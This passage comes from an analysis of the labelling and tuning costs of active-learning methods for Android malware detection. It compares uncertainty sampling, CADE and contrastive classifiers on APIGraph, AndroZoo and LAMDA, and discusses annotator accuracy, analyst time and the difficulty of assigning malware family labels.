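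The rule treats c as a fixed price for a correct label, but annotators make mistakes. Totakura and colleagues paid crowd workers to classify 3,000 texts from each dataset. The workers were right 74% of the time on news, 79% on complaints and 57% on film plots. In the experiments, each selector had a budget of 100 units per round, and each worker cost between 1 and 10 units, with more accurate workers costing more.

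On the news articles, random selection yielded about 19 labels per round, 13 of them correct, at 7.5 units per correct label. Incremental, which sends the same text to several workers, yielded 4 labels, 3 of them correct, at 30 units per correct label. Incremental still gave the best accuracy on film plots, where the workers were least reliable. The method with the cheapest correct labels isn't always the best choice, because its wrong labels also enter the training set.

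This matters for the break-even rule because some selectors send analysts harder examples than others. If uncertainty sampling picks apps that take an analyst ten minutes each and CADE picks apps that take six, 100 labels from uncertainty sampling take as much analyst time as about 167 from CADE. But CADE, which selects by distance, could equally well pick strange apps that take longer to analyse. A team can measure the difference by recording how long its analysts spend on each selector's picks.

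### Tuning

Methods with more settings take more computation to tune. For the hierarchical contrastive classifier on the older datasets, Herzog and colleagues trained 96 initial models per dataset, one for each combination of two optimisers, four learning rates, three learning-rate schedules and four training lengths. They then tried two learning-rate scales, two training lengths and both optimisers for the monthly updates. They tried only two training lengths for the ordinary network and three values of one setting for the linear SVM.

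Training the 96 initial models on APIGraph's first year takes about 515 million passes, roughly 50 times as many as CADE's monthly refit on Hypercube. At the slow rates measured by Haque and colleagues, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000, equal to five to ten months of the saving in the favourable case. Larger batches would again reduce the cost, perhaps by a lot.

The best settings differed between datasets, so a team can't simply copy them. The best monthly update on APIGraph ran for 100 epochs, while the best on AndroZoo ran for 50 epochs at one-fifteenth of the learning rate. CADE also needs tuning, because its results can depend heavily on the margin.

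Tuning also uses labels. To compare settings by F1 over six validation months, as Chen and colleagues did, a team needs the true label of every app that arrived in that time. On APIGraph that is about 24,000 apps, which would take 300 working days to review at 80 a day. Researchers get these labels from antivirus verdicts that have had years to stabilize. A team working on current data would have to label a random sample instead, and a small sample can't distinguish settings that differ by a point or two of F1.

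Tuning uncertainty sampling may be more worthwhile than switching to CADE. On APIGraph, with uncertainty sampling, 200 labels a month and retraining from scratch, the ordinary network scored 87.0% in Chen and colleagues' replay and 92.2% in Herzog and colleagues'. The replays differ in more than tuning, including the network's design, but this five-point gap is larger than any difference between CADE and uncertainty sampling on APIGraph in Chen and colleagues' rebuilt comparison.

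### Family labels

The break-even rule changes if the contrastive method needs more information per label, as CADE and the hierarchical classifier do when they use malware families. With separate label costs c_u and c_c, the contrastive method is cheaper when

B_c × c_c + M_c < B_u × c_u + M_u.

If a review takes six minutes, naming the family adds three for a malicious app, and half the selected apps are malicious, the average label takes 7.5 minutes. In the favourable APIGraph case, CADE's 200 labels then take as much time as 250 ordinary ones, so the saving falls from 2.5 analyst-days to about 1.9. There would be no saving if naming families doubled the average time per label.

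The experiments with family labels required none of this, because researchers took the family names from antivirus reports. That works for well-known families but fails for many newer apps. Haque and colleagues count 24,791 singletons, malware samples that appear only once, among LAMDA's 46,355 malicious apps from 2020, and 24,083 among the 35,627 from 2021. In APIGraph, the yearly number never exceeded 68.

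When a family has only one known member, a contrastive loss has no pair of similar apps to learn from. CADE's score for that family is also undefined, because it divides by the median absolute deviation of the family's distances, which is zero when there is only one distance. A team could pool all such apps in one wide group, which risks making new malware look familiar, or pay analysts to work out which of them belong together.

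Pseudo loss can work without family labels, but F1 was 1.2 points lower without them in Chen and colleagues' ablation. A team would have to decide whether that difference justifies the extra analysis needed to assign families, which is likely to be slowest for the new families that matter most.
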